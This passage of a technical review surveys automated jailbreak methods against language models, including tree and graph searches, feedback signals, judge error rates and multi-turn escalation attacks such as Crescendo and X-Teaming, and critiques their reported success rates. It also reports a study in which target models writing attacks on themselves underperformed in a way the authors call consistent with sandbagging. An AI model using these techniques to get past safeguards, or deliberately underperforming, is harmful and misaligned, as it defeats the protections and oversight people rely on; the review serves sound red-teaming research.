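TAP's branches don't share information, so the attacker model may repeat a mistake on one branch that it has already made on another. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (GAP; Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a shared memory to TAP. GAP stores the highest-scoring attempts from all branches and gives the attacker model the best ten whenever the model writes a new prompt. The memory also carries over from one request to the next.

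On 50 AdvBench requests and three target models, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker for both methods, GAP averaged 94.7% success with 10.8 queries and TAP averaged 82.7% with 19.1. GAP's success rate was 14 points higher on GPT-3.5 and 22 points higher on Gemma 2 9B, but both methods reached 96% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The GAP paper's headline improvement of 20.8% is relative and comes from a version of GAP with a much larger attacker model, so the 12-point average gain better measures what the new search adds.

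Even this gain may not come from sharing between branches. A search ends at its first success, so branches working on the same request can only share near misses. Complete successes in the memory come from earlier requests, and a framing that worked on one request may work on many others. Schwartz and colleagues would have needed a version that empties the memory after every request to separate these effects. Because the memory carries over, the results can also depend on the order of the requests.

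*Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) shares information more directly, since its attacker model can read recent attempts on several branches and combine them into one new prompt. The evaluator also grades each candidate's relevance to the request, and only the ten most relevant go to the target in each round. Because this selection happens before the target replies, it saves more calls than TAP's score cut, but it favours relevant prompts over those that have nearly worked.

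With Vicuna as the attacker, this method succeeded on 20% of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with the 4% that Mehrotra and colleagues had reported for TAP. When Akbar-Tajari and colleagues changed the attacker to Mixtral, a stronger model, the rate rose to 62%. The stronger attacker therefore added 42 points, compared with 16 from the better search. On GPT-4 the method succeeded slightly more often than TAP (94% against 90%) but used more queries (34.3 against 28.8). The results for Claude 3 are unreliable because the paper gives a success rate of 68% in one place and 12% in another for what appears to be the same setup.

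### Branching conversations

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) applies the same kind of search to conversations with several turns. Each node of the tree is a whole conversation, and the attacker model writes several possible next messages for it. The judge scores every reply from 0 to 10, and the program ranks conversations by their total score so far. If the target provides part of the sought material on one branch, the program makes that material available to the others. An AI system called Zochi did most of the research for the paper, and people checked the code and results.

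On 100 JailbreakBench requests to GPT-4, Tempest succeeded 41% of the time with one branch and 97% with five. Five independent tries with a 41% success rate would succeed on up to 93% of requests (1 − 0.59⁵). More tries alone could therefore account for nearly all of the increase, so the result is not strong evidence for tree search.

In practice, restarts can fall well short of that ceiling. Zhou and Arel also tested GOAT, in which a model holds a single conversation with the target and draws on several known techniques. It succeeded on 46.6% of requests at the first attempt and 87.9% within ten, whereas the formula gives more than 99% for ten. The ten attempts took 60 queries, and Tempest averaged 48 per successful attack, so the tree probably has some advantage over restarts. But GOAT uses different instructions from Tempest. A fairer test would restart Tempest's one-branch version until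 it had used as many queries as the full version. Testing another version without the sharing would show how much the sharing contributes.

Beam search has a further limitation in conversations, where a slow opening may pay off later. Once a branch falls out of the top few, it is gone for good. Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, keeps the whole tree and can return to a neglected branch. *LLaVAShield* (2025) applies it to models that accept images as well as text, in four steps:

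1. Starting from the beginning of the conversation, the program follows existing branches until it reaches a point with an untried continuation.
2. The attacker model writes a new message there, and the target replies.
3. The two models play the conversation forward for a few more turns, to find out where it leads.
4. The program passes the final score back up the path and updates its estimate for every branch along the way.

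*MUSE* (2025) uses the same steps for text conversations, with a reward of 1 for a successful conversation and 0 for a failed one. The search chooses a branch based on its past reward and how often the program has tried it. A constant sets how strongly the search favours less-explored branches.

The method can also search over rounds. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025), each branch is a type of rewrite, and the target receives every prompt without any conversation history. With eight types of rewrite and up to eight rewrites in a row, there are 8^8 (about 16.8 million) full-length sequences, far too many to try.

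Monte Carlo search is expensive for a tester who pays for every target call. Playing a conversation forward by three turns to evaluate one new message takes four target calls instead of one. Published budgets don't always show these extra calls. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* limits the number of nodes evaluated, but some nodes need several model calls, so a limit of 100 nodes isn't comparable to 100 target calls in TAP. Jao and Lampinen suggest evaluating each new branch with a value probe, which could make playing the conversation forward unnecessary for developers with access to the target's weights.

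## The feedback that guides each rewrite

After a failed round, a program can give the attacker model a yes-or-no verdict, a graded score, the target's reply, a written critique of the attempt, or the probabilities the target assigned to certain words. Some of these provide far more information than others.

### How much each signal tells the attacker

Information theory measures signals in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question is worth one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one of them is nearly certain. If a prompt succeeds with probability p, a perfect verdict is worth on average

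H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For p = 2%, that is 0.14 bits, and most of it comes from the rare successes, which end the search anyway. A verdict of failure is worth only 0.03 bits. A score from 1 to 10 can be worth up to 3.3 bits, but only if the judge uses the whole scale about equally often. If nearly every failure gets a 1, the score is little better than a verdict.

The text of a reply can be much more useful, because a refusal may identify the part of the prompt that caused it. Stock refusals don't provide this information. Suppose a prompt failed either because of its subject or because of the story around the subject. If the target would send the same refusal in both cases, that refusal doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. A refusal that is ten times more likely under the second explanation would shift the odds tenfold toward it. After twenty identical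 refusals, the attacker model has a list of twenty failed prompts, but no information about which came closest or what to change.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this idea into a formula. If each query leaks I bits about whether an attack will succeed, an attacker who wants a failure probability of at most ε needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. For a failure probability of 1%, that is about 66 queries at 0.1 bits each and 660 at 0.01 bits. When the signal carries almost no information, as with identical refusals, they put the cost at roughly 1/ε queries, which is the cost of blind guessing.

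Tests of the formula covered seven models and three tasks: jailbreaking, extracting hidden system prompts, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. For PAIR and the gradient-based token search, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the leaked information. Attacks needed about a thousand queries with only the reply's text, about a hundred with token probabilities as well, and a few dozen with the target's visible reasoning. Paraphrasing that ignored the replies needed far more queries and didn't follow the formula.

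The scaling is more useful than the absolute numbers, which are much higher than those in the original PAIR tests. The proof also treats an attack as identifying a hidden fact, whereas a jailbreak attacker has to write a prompt that works. Even feedback that explains exactly why a prompt failed may not help the attacker model write a better one.

### Token probabilities as feedback

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, argue that verdicts are too sparse to guide a long search, and use token probabilities instead. For each request, they choose an opening with which a compliant reply might begin. The loss of a prompt P is then

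L(P) = −log Pr(opening | P),

so a lower loss means that the target is more likely to begin with the opening. One of their examples has two prompts with losses of 3.7 and 5.9. With natural logarithms, these correspond to probabilities of about 2.5% and 0.27%. Both prompts would usually fail and get the same verdict, but the loss shows that the first made the opening nine times as likely.

Each round of their method has five steps:

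1. The attacker model writes 16 prompts from its current instructions.
2. The program calculates each prompt's loss and sorts the prompts.
3. A feedback model compares eight of the sorted prompts and explains in words why the better ones are better. It does this eight times, with different samples.
4. A refiner model uses each explanation to write a new version of the instructions.
5. The program scores each version by the lowest loss among the prompts it produces, keeps the best 32 versions, and continues from the best one.

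Over 15 rounds, the method takes 240 target replies and up to 1,920 further loss calculations per request. With Mixtral as the attacker and 50 HarmBench requests, it succeeded on 60% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 34% for PAIR and 48% for TAP. PAIR's rate is far above the 4% in its original test, which used different requests and a different judge. On a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against jailbreaks, the method succeeded on 44% of requests, PAIR on 22% and TAP on 32%. The advantage was greatest with a weak attacker, Vicuna, which succeeded on 64% of requests to the ordinary Llama 3 8B with this method, 20% with PAIR and 18% with TAP. The methods didn't use equal amounts of computation, so part of these gains may come from the extra computation.

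Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the feedback itself in two ways. First, they measured how the refined instructions changed the attacker model's chance of writing each of the 16 earlier prompts. Over 100 rounds, the low-loss prompts generally became more likely relative to the high-loss ones, so the attacker model was changing as intended. Second, they gave the feedback model the prompts in reverse order. Its explanations reversed too, and the attack success rate fell. This shows that the content of the feedback matters, not just the extra model calls. It doesn't measure how much good feedback adds, because reversed feedback steers the attacker model towards prompts that the target is more likely to refuse, which is worse than giving no feedback.

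The method also kept finding jailbreaks for longer than PAIR did. When the researchers extended PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama 2, it found only two jailbreaks after the third round, or 11% of its total. Their own method found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round, and 57% against the hardened Llama 3. The loss is better evidence that feedback helped than these later successes are, since fresh retries would also produce some. It fell until about the tenth round and then levelled off, whereas prompts from unchanged instructions would show no steady improvement.

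Most closed models don't provide the probabilities this method needs, so the researchers calculated the loss on three open models and sent all the resulting prompts to the closed model. This succeeded on 56% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR reached 16% on both with DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, as the attacker. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that an attacker's own reasoning can't replace a good signal, but the comparison is less clear because sending many prompts also gives an attack many chances. When the loss came only from Llama 2, sending just the best prompt succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4o, and sending all of them succeeded on 94%.

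### Who should diagnose a failure

A written critique depends on what the critic can observe. This matters most for agents, models that use tools and act on a user's behalf. When an attack on an agent fails, the agent may have rejected it, prioritized another instruction, failed to find a file, or received an error from a tool. The final reply can be the same in all four cases, but each requires a different revision.

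Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, asked whether the target could explain why an attack on it had failed. They split the rewriting step into diagnosis and proposal, and gave each job either to the session in which the attack had just failed or to a separate session of the same model. The attacks were either harmful instructions from the user or prompt injections. A program checked the state of a simulated workplace to determine whether the harmful action had taken place, so a reply that only sounded compliant didn't count as a success.

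| Who diagnoses | Who proposes the next attack | All attacks | Direct instructions | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target's session gave better feedback, especially for prompt injections, where failures depend on the steps leading up to them. Much of the benefit seems to come from the target's recorded reasoning. When Kang and colleagues removed it before asking for the diagnosis, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. With Anthropic's Opus 4.7, for example, the rate for direct instructions dropped from 42% to 25%.

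The target was much worse at turning its diagnosis into a new attack. It refused on 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate session wrote the attack. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the context, which contained both the harmful goal and the target's own safety instructions. Refusals don't fully explain the weaker performance, though. GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks in one agent framework, but its success rate with direct instructions still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The researchers consider this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but they don't claim to know the motive, and difficulty switching roles would produce much the same results.

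With the newer GPT-5.5, splitting the work between the target and a separate attacker again worked best in all four settings. But letting the target write the attack lowered results by only 2 to 11 points, and in three settings the target did better at both jobs than separate sessions did. The target's weakness at proposing attacks may therefore depend heavily on the model. The tables for two of the work domains list the same figures for direct attacks, apparently through a copying error, so the detailed results need some care.

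Getting a diagnosis from the target requires another reply after every failure, which the success rates don't account for. If a tester counts every target call, the same number of calls allows only about half as many attempts, and a gain of six points might disappear.

### Refining against a trained scorer

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) refines prompts without querying the target model. It is designed to produce large sets of varied harmful prompts, so it has no fixed requests to work from. An attacker model writes prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, such as a pharmacist or an engineer, and a scorer rates them. To train the scorer, the researchers sent a small batch of prompts to six small models and counted how many gave an unsafe reply to each prompt. The scorer learned to predict this count (0 to 6) from the prompt alone. High-scoring prompts go into the dataset,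 and low-scoring ones go back to the attacker model for another attempt.

Diao and colleagues tested this loop on 50,000 prompts that had scored 0. With Mistral Large as the attacker, the three rounds produced 618, 611 and 613 prompts that scored 5 or 6. Each round's total was about 1.2% of the starting set, roughly what independent attempts with a fixed chance of success would produce. The much smaller Mistral 7B produced more than twice as many in total, but its count fell from 1,628 in the first round to 1,194 in the third. Neither pattern suggests that the attacker models built on earlier rounds. Every prompt sent back had scored 0, so the attackers had no differences in score to learn from, and the scores served more to filter prompts than to guide the rewriting.

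The refined prompts worked much better than the originals. On GPT-4o, the first round's prompts succeeded 61.5% of the time, compared with 6% for the originals. But the researchers had selected the refined prompts for high scores and the originals for a score of 0, so the gap mainly confirms that the scorer can predict which prompts will work on larger models. That is useful because scoring a prompt takes little compute. The classifier Llama Guard 2 both labelled the scorer's training data and judged the final results, so any kind of harmless reply that it misclassifies as harmful would raise both the scores and the reported success rate.

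### How often judges are wrong

Before choosing a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks it marks as successes, and its false-negative rate is the share of real successes it misses.

| Judge | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives |
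|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, a small language model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Of the judges Chao and colleagues compared for PAIR, GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but they chose Llama Guard for its low rate of false positives. Llama Guard missed 47% of jailbreaks, so in a refinement loop it will often score a working prompt as a failure, and the attacker model will then change that prompt. TAP uses GPT-4 as its judge, and Mehrotra and colleagues also checked the target's replies by hand.

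Judges have since improved, though unevenly. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. Its false-positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9%. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. On the set that left out plain refusals, and so contained only the harder cases, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it marked as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks.

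Other recent measurements vary widely, so a judge's error rate in one setting is a poor guide to its error rate in another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 2.3% false positives and 23.6% false negatives for a combination of three judges on 600 attempts. The false-positive rate rose to 7.6% for chemical threats, and the judges missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. In *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests conversations, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, whereas in the PAIR comparison it was cautious about doing so.

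The judge in *ATTCK-R* (2026) guides the attacker during the attack and also decides the result. *ATTCK-R* estimates the judge's false positive rate at 12% and its false negative rate at 15%, and from these derives an error of only about 2.5 points in the attack success rate. The error is that small only if the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out, which happens when roughly 35% to 54% of attacks actually succeed. If only 5% succeeded, the measured success rate would be almost 16%.

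### How false successes add up

Repeated tries give the judge many chances to be wrong. If it has a false-positive rate of α and its errors are independent, the formula for fresh retries also gives the chance of at least one false success in B failed tries:

1 − (1 − α)^B.

If a judge's false positive rate is 13%, close to the estimates for the judge in *ATTCK-R* and for GPT-4 in the PAIR comparison, an attack that gets 20 tries would appear to succeed 94% of the time even if the target refused every try.

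| False-positive rate | 5 tries | 20 tries | 90 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 88% |
| 7% | 30% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 13% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A judge's errors aren't independent. Judges rarely mistake a flat refusal for a jailbreak, but they may repeatedly misjudge a vague story or a request whose harm is debatable. Suppose a judge is wrong 65% of the time on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. Its average false-positive rate is still 13%, but after 20 tries about 20% of requests have a false success, rather than the 94% expected if errors were independent. PAIR's results confirm that assuming independence can greatly overstate the problem. Against Claude 2.1, PAIR could use 90 calls on each of 100 requests, and Llama Guard reported no successes. Independent errors at a 7% rate would have produced about 630 false successes in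 those 9,000 replies.

False successes matter more as targets improve, so a judge that is adequate for a weak model can be almost useless for a strong one. At the error rates in the PAIR comparison, about 88% of the successes that Llama Guard reports will be real if half of all attempts succeed. If only 2% succeed, the share falls to 13%, because the judge then has many more failures to misread.

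Refinement can also raise the judge's error rate. An attacker model that learns to avoid flat refusals will get more evasive and half-compliant replies, which are the hardest to judge correctly. In TAP, an overrated prompt stays in the tree and is used to generate the next prompts, and in a system with shared memory it can also influence later requests. The search then gets better at finding prompts that the judge counts as successes even though the target hasn't complied. Measuring the judge's error rate on ordinary replies won't reveal this.

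*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest human check so far, collected labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had already marked as harmful. By its counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, although the text assigns the percentages to the wrong groups. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. This test is hard because it leaves out all the easy refusals, but a loop that stops at its first reported success selects replies in much the same way. Correcting for false positives affected best-of-N sampling most. On the smallest target, its success rate fell from the highest of the methods compared to the lowest.

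The evidence that optimising against a judge makes matters worse is weaker. The study included a version of the token search that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts. On one target, a separate judge ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% of the time for this attack, compared with 64% for the ordinary token search. Human labellers found replies from later in the attacks no more harmful than earlier ones. But they labelled only replies that had already passed a judge, so the study could miss an attack that turned more refusals into harmful answers.

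Using one judge to guide the loop and another to count successes would remove some of this bias, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with more than half the time overall. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first. People can also check the final results, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did for every jailbreak they reported. This is practical for a loop that stops at its first success, because a test with 50 requests leaves at most 50 replies to read.

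## Attacks that unfold over a conversation

In a conversational attack, unlike in PAIR and TAP, the target keeps the history. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the target's reply at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}),

where q_t is the attacker's message, M is the target, and H_{t−1} contains every earlier message and reply. Each message draws a reply and also changes the context in which the target reads the next message. A harmless reply can help the attack by providing material for a later message to build on. A refusal can hurt it, because the target sees that refusal again on every later turn.

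After each reply, the program can advance to the next turn, retry the same turn with a reworded message, roll back to an earlier turn, restart the conversation, or stop. Retrying and rolling back can remove a refusal from the history, because the program usually sends the full history with each call and can edit it first. These options make attempts harder to count. A five-turn conversation takes at least five calls to the target, so one successful conversation may use as many calls as five separate prompts.

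### Five designs

Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, opens with a general question and escalates by referring back to the target's own replies. The attacker model follows one fixed set of instructions and writes each message after reading the conversation so far. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a judge scores every reply from 1 to 5. The attacker rewords its message and retries after a score of 1, which means a refusal, and moves the conversation forward after any other score short of success.

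Chain of Attack drafts several sequences of messages in advance, picks one, and works through it. After each turn, the program measures how close the target's reply is in meaning to the harmful goal. It compares this score with the scores for the previous reply and for the target's reply to the same message without any history. If the new reply is closer to the goal than both, the program moves on to the next message. If it is further away than both, the program rolls back, and otherwise it retries. The comparison with the reply without history shows whether the history is helping, but it requires an extra reply from the target on every turn.

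Foot-in-the-Door takes its name from the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The attacking program plans a sequence of requests in advance, starting with something harmless and moving towards the goal in small steps. When the target refuses, the program either inserts an intermediate step or tries to bring the target's earlier reply closer to what the attacker had asked for.

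ActorBreaker and X-Teaming vary the whole conversation. ActorBreaker identifies several "actors" related to the harmful goal, plans a conversation around one of them, and restarts with another if the first plan fails. X-Teaming prepares a set of strategies, each with a persona, a context and a plan for every turn, but writes the messages as the conversation develops. If a message doesn't beat the best score so far, a language model critiques it and the attacker model revises it. If the conversation fails, X-Teaming restarts with the next strategy.

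### Rankings under equal budgets and stricter judging

The original papers on these attacks used different budgets, judges and retry rules, so their success rates aren't comparable. To compare the attacks fairly, Zhang and colleagues split each one into five interchangeable modules:

- The attack strategy sets the overall plan, such as a persona or a series of topics.
- Prompt generation turns the plan into messages, either in advance or during the conversation.
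- The evaluation function is the judge.
- Prompt refinement rewrites a message when the program retries a turn.
- Flow control decides whether to advance, retry, roll back, restart or stop.

They tested the attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, with Qwen 2.5 32B as the attacker model and GPT-4o as the judge. Conversations had at most five turns. With a large budget, each attack kept roughly its original settings and could have up to 50 exchanges with the target. With a small budget, it had 10 exchanges, at most three retries per turn, and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues also counted successes in two ways: by the attack's own judge, and by agreement among three judges taken from the earlier papers. The results for GPT-4o as the target were:

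| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, all judges | Small budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of the five, rose from fourth place to first, while Foot-in-the-Door fell from third to last. The order also changed on GPT-5. Under the original conditions, Chain of Attack led with 81.1% and Crescendo came last with 24.1%. With the small budget and all three judges, X-Teaming led with 25.2%, followed by Crescendo with 18.3% and Chain of Attack with 11.3%.

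The smaller budget most reduced the success rates of attacks that rely on restarts or repeated backtracking. Across the four targets, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points and X-Teaming's by 16 to 31, while Crescendo's changed by at most 5. ActorBreaker used one actor with the small budget and up to five with the large one. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 30.8% of requests with the small budget and 64.8% with the large one. Five independent tries with a 30.8% chance each would succeed on up to 84% of requests, so the extra tries alone could explain the improvement.

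The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. Foot-in-the-Door lost about 69 points on GPT-4o when all three judges had to agree, and Chain of Attack lost 43. Both use yes-or-no judges that accept replies the five-point judge rejects. This comparison may somewhat understate how well the two attacks work, though. If a run stops as soon as its own judge reports a success, a lenient judge can end it before the attack gets a reply that the other judges would accept.

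Agreement among the three judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them are GPT-4o with different instructions. The budgets weren't perfectly equal either, since Chain of Attack's extra reply without history doesn't seem to count as a separate exchange. With 159 requests, two attacks need to differ by about 10 points for the difference to stand out clearly from sampling error. Under the strictest conditions, Crescendo and X-Teaming were 4 to 8 points apart on every target, so the test doesn't show which is better. Foot-in-the-Door's fall is far too large to be due to chance.

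### Which modules make the difference

To find out what drives success, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and swapped in modules from the other attacks. They changed prompt generation, then refinement, then flow control, and kept the best option at each stage. This test used GPT-4o as the target and allowed 20 exchanges. Prompt generation explained most of the variation, and every alternative to Crescendo's generator substantially lowered the success rate. Good refinement and flow control added moderate gains.

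Feedback may still matter a lot, because Crescendo's generator reads the target's replies before it writes each new message. Much of the attack's adaptation therefore happens during prompt generation, and the refinement module only handles retries of a failed turn. X-Teaming's generator also writes messages during the conversation, while the other three attacks plan them in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that responding to the target may explain why Crescendo and X-Teaming get stronger results.

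The test design also favoured Crescendo. To make the modules compatible, the researchers limited each rival generator to a single plan, so Chain of Attack could no longer draft several sequences and choose the best. The rival generators also had to work with Crescendo's refinement and flow control modules, which Crescendo's own generator was built for.

The best combination, CrescendoX, uses Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. It beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 targets, according to the five-point judge alone. On GPT-5, CrescendoX succeeded on 38.7% of requests, X-Teaming on 32.7% and Crescendo on 25.2%. The two exceptions were both Claude models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo reached 30.8%, CrescendoX 24.5% and X-Teaming 3.1%. Three defences made little difference to CrescendoX, which still succeeded on at least 79% of requests to Llama 3 70B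 and 80% to GPT-4o. The researchers chose the modules using only GPT-4o, so the gains on other models are good evidence that the combination generalises, at least on these 159 requests.

They also tested whether an attack needs a prepared list of different strategies. They compared two versions that both used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. One generated messages from a new X-Teaming strategy in every run, and the other reused Crescendo's single strategy and varied the messages with a high sampling temperature. The test covered 15 runs, and the program dropped each request once it had succeeded. The Crescendo version reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while the X-Teaming version improved more slowly and ended at about the same level.

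The wording of the prompts helps explain this. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the prompts for the same request were across runs, with higher scores meaning less variety. With GPT-4o as the target, X-Teaming's opening messages scored 0.77 and Crescendo's 0.81, so the prepared strategies did produce more varied openings. Averaged over all turns, the scores were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.82, perhaps because different strategies lead to similar messages as each conversation approaches the same goal. But similarity scores don't measure whether two attacks expose the same weakness, so a list of strategies may still help a tester who wants to find many distinct weaknesses.

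### Do turns help more than retries?

Studies of conversational attacks often compare the success rate after several turns with the rate after one. In *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025), an attacker model, Grok 3 Mini, sends a disguised version of the request. If the target refuses, the attacker reads the refusal and writes a follow-up in the same conversation. The system also stores techniques that have worked and suggests them for later requests. In a typical result, it succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 86% of requests within five turns, compared with 35% in one. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to the adaptive conversation.

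Repetition alone could explain the jump from 35% to 86%. If all requests were equally hard, five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of them. But 88% is an upper limit, and real retries could fall well below it, so the jump doesn't show whether the conversation helped.

The tests in *MultiBreak* give some idea of the size of this shortfall. *MultiBreak* tested five targets with fixed conversations from several datasets, sending each conversation once, five times and ten times, and counted a success if any try worked. Where one try succeeded on 34% to 44% of the conversations, five tries succeeded on 50% to 78%. If all the conversations had been equally hard, five tries would have succeeded on 87% to 94%. In the case closest to AutoAdv's starting point, the success rate rose from 34% after one try to 56% after five and 63% after ten.

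If retries of AutoAdv's opening prompt behaved like this, they would have stopped far short of 86%, and the later turns must have added something. But AutoAdv's attacker model can write a new prompt for each try, which should work better than resending the same text. Even if the later turns did better than retries, the conversation history might not be the reason, because the follow-up messages use different instructions from the opening one and the stored techniques may also help. A fairer test would send the same kinds of messages in five separate one-turn conversations, using the same stored techniques.

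In a later version of the paper, Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025) report 95% success within six turns on the same target and describe this as a 24% improvement over one turn. If they mean percentage points, the first turn succeeded about 71% of the time, and six independent tries could reach 99.9%, so retries alone could again account for the result. As with PAIR, removing the human-written examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the success rate most, from 95% to 78%. Removing the stored techniques lowered it to 89%, and removing the automatic temperature adjustment lowered it to 88%.

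The later version's scoring is lenient too. An evaluator model rates how convincing (C) and how specific (L) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and sets R to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score is

(C + L + 5(1 − R)) / 15,

and anything above 0.5 counts as a jailbreak. A reply that isn't a refusal passes unless it gets the lowest rating on both scales. A refusal can also pass if C and L add up to 8 or more. Because false successes add up, this raises the multi-turn figure more than the single-turn one.

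### How much of the history a successful attack needs

If a multi-turn jailbreak depends on the conversation history, it should fail as a single prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* with M2S, three fixed formats that combine all the attacker's messages into one prompt and leave out the target's replies. They applied M2S to 537 conversations in which people had already jailbroken a model, and tested the resulting prompts on four targets.

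| Target | Original conversation | Three single-prompt versions | Best of the three for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–62.6%, and 63.1% | 70.6% |

The paper's headline range of 70.6% to 95.9% comes from the last column, which compares three tries with one. Taken separately, six of the twelve single-prompt results were higher than the original conversation's and six were lower. Compression therefore often preserved an attack's success, but the share of replies with the highest possible harmfulness score fell in ten of the twelve cases.

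This comparison also puts the conversations at a disadvantage, because people wrote the messages in response to other models, and a later message may not fit what the new target has just said. Some tactics did depend on the conversation, such as asking the target to continue after a refusal. Even where one prompt was enough, someone had first found its contents by talking to a model.

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the beginning of successful attacks but kept the conversation format. They sent only the last few messages in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original score, within a small tolerance. It averaged roughly half the length of the conversation for attacks by X-Teaming and by TROJail, a trained attacker model. Across 111 successful five-turn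 attacks by X-Teaming, the average was 51%. In more than half of the two-turn successes, the last message alone was enough.

The 51% figure is less informative than it looks, because every length tested gives the attack another chance to succeed. Even if the history made no difference and every replay had a 20% chance of recovering the score, the shortest successful replay of a five-turn attack would average 51% of the full length, counting only attacks that recovered the score at least once. The experiment does show that many attacks can work again without their early turns. Repeating each length several times would show how reliably they do so. Wei and colleagues also point out that the early turns may have helped the attacker model discover the later messages, even if the later messages now work on the target without them.

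### Evidence that the history changes the target's behaviour

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines the target's internal activations during Crescendo attacks. By the end of a successful conversation, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. The conversation history therefore has a measurable effect on the target. Crescendo could also get past circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content. But this version of the defence was trained on single-turn examples, so its failure may be due more to a gap in the training data than to an inherent advantage of conversations. The measurements also can't show whether one long prompt with the same content would have the same effect.

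Comparisons of success rates have similar problems. *MultiBreak* reports that conversations succeed more often than single prompts for the same harmful requests, and that the gap grows with the number of turns. In one comparison, the categories hardest to attack with single prompts had success rates up to 44.8% higher with six turns. But different models wrote the single prompts and the conversations, so the gap may partly reflect better writing. Ha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three automated single-turn attacks never succeeded against a hardened model, while people using several turns succeeded 70.4% of the time. That comparison changes the attacker as well as the number of turns.

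Conversation history can also make an attack less effective. Wei and colleagues gave X-Teaming five turns on each of 159 HarmBench requests, then five more if those failed. They tried three ways to continue: from the end of the failed conversation, from its highest-scoring turn with the full history, and from the same turn with only as much of that history as a replay needed to reproduce the turn's score. Averaged over six targets, the extra turns raised the success rate by 8.8, 10.5 and 17.4 percentage points respectively. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest targets, the rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0%, 25.1% and 33.9%.

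Wei and colleagues didn't include a second, fresh five-turn conversation in this comparison. If the attack's success rate against a target is p after the first five turns, an independent second conversation could add at most p(1 − p), which averages 17.5 points across the six targets. The best way to continue X-Teaming gained almost exactly this maximum, and continuing from the end of the failed conversation gained half as much.

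With ActorBreaker, the shortened history added 19.2 points, above the limit of 15.6 for a fresh conversation, so selected history probably did help there. But the shortened version used 8.6 target calls per failed request, compared with about 6.1 for the other two, because the program had to replay several possible histories before continuing.

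## Strategy libraries, archives and autonomous red-teaming agents

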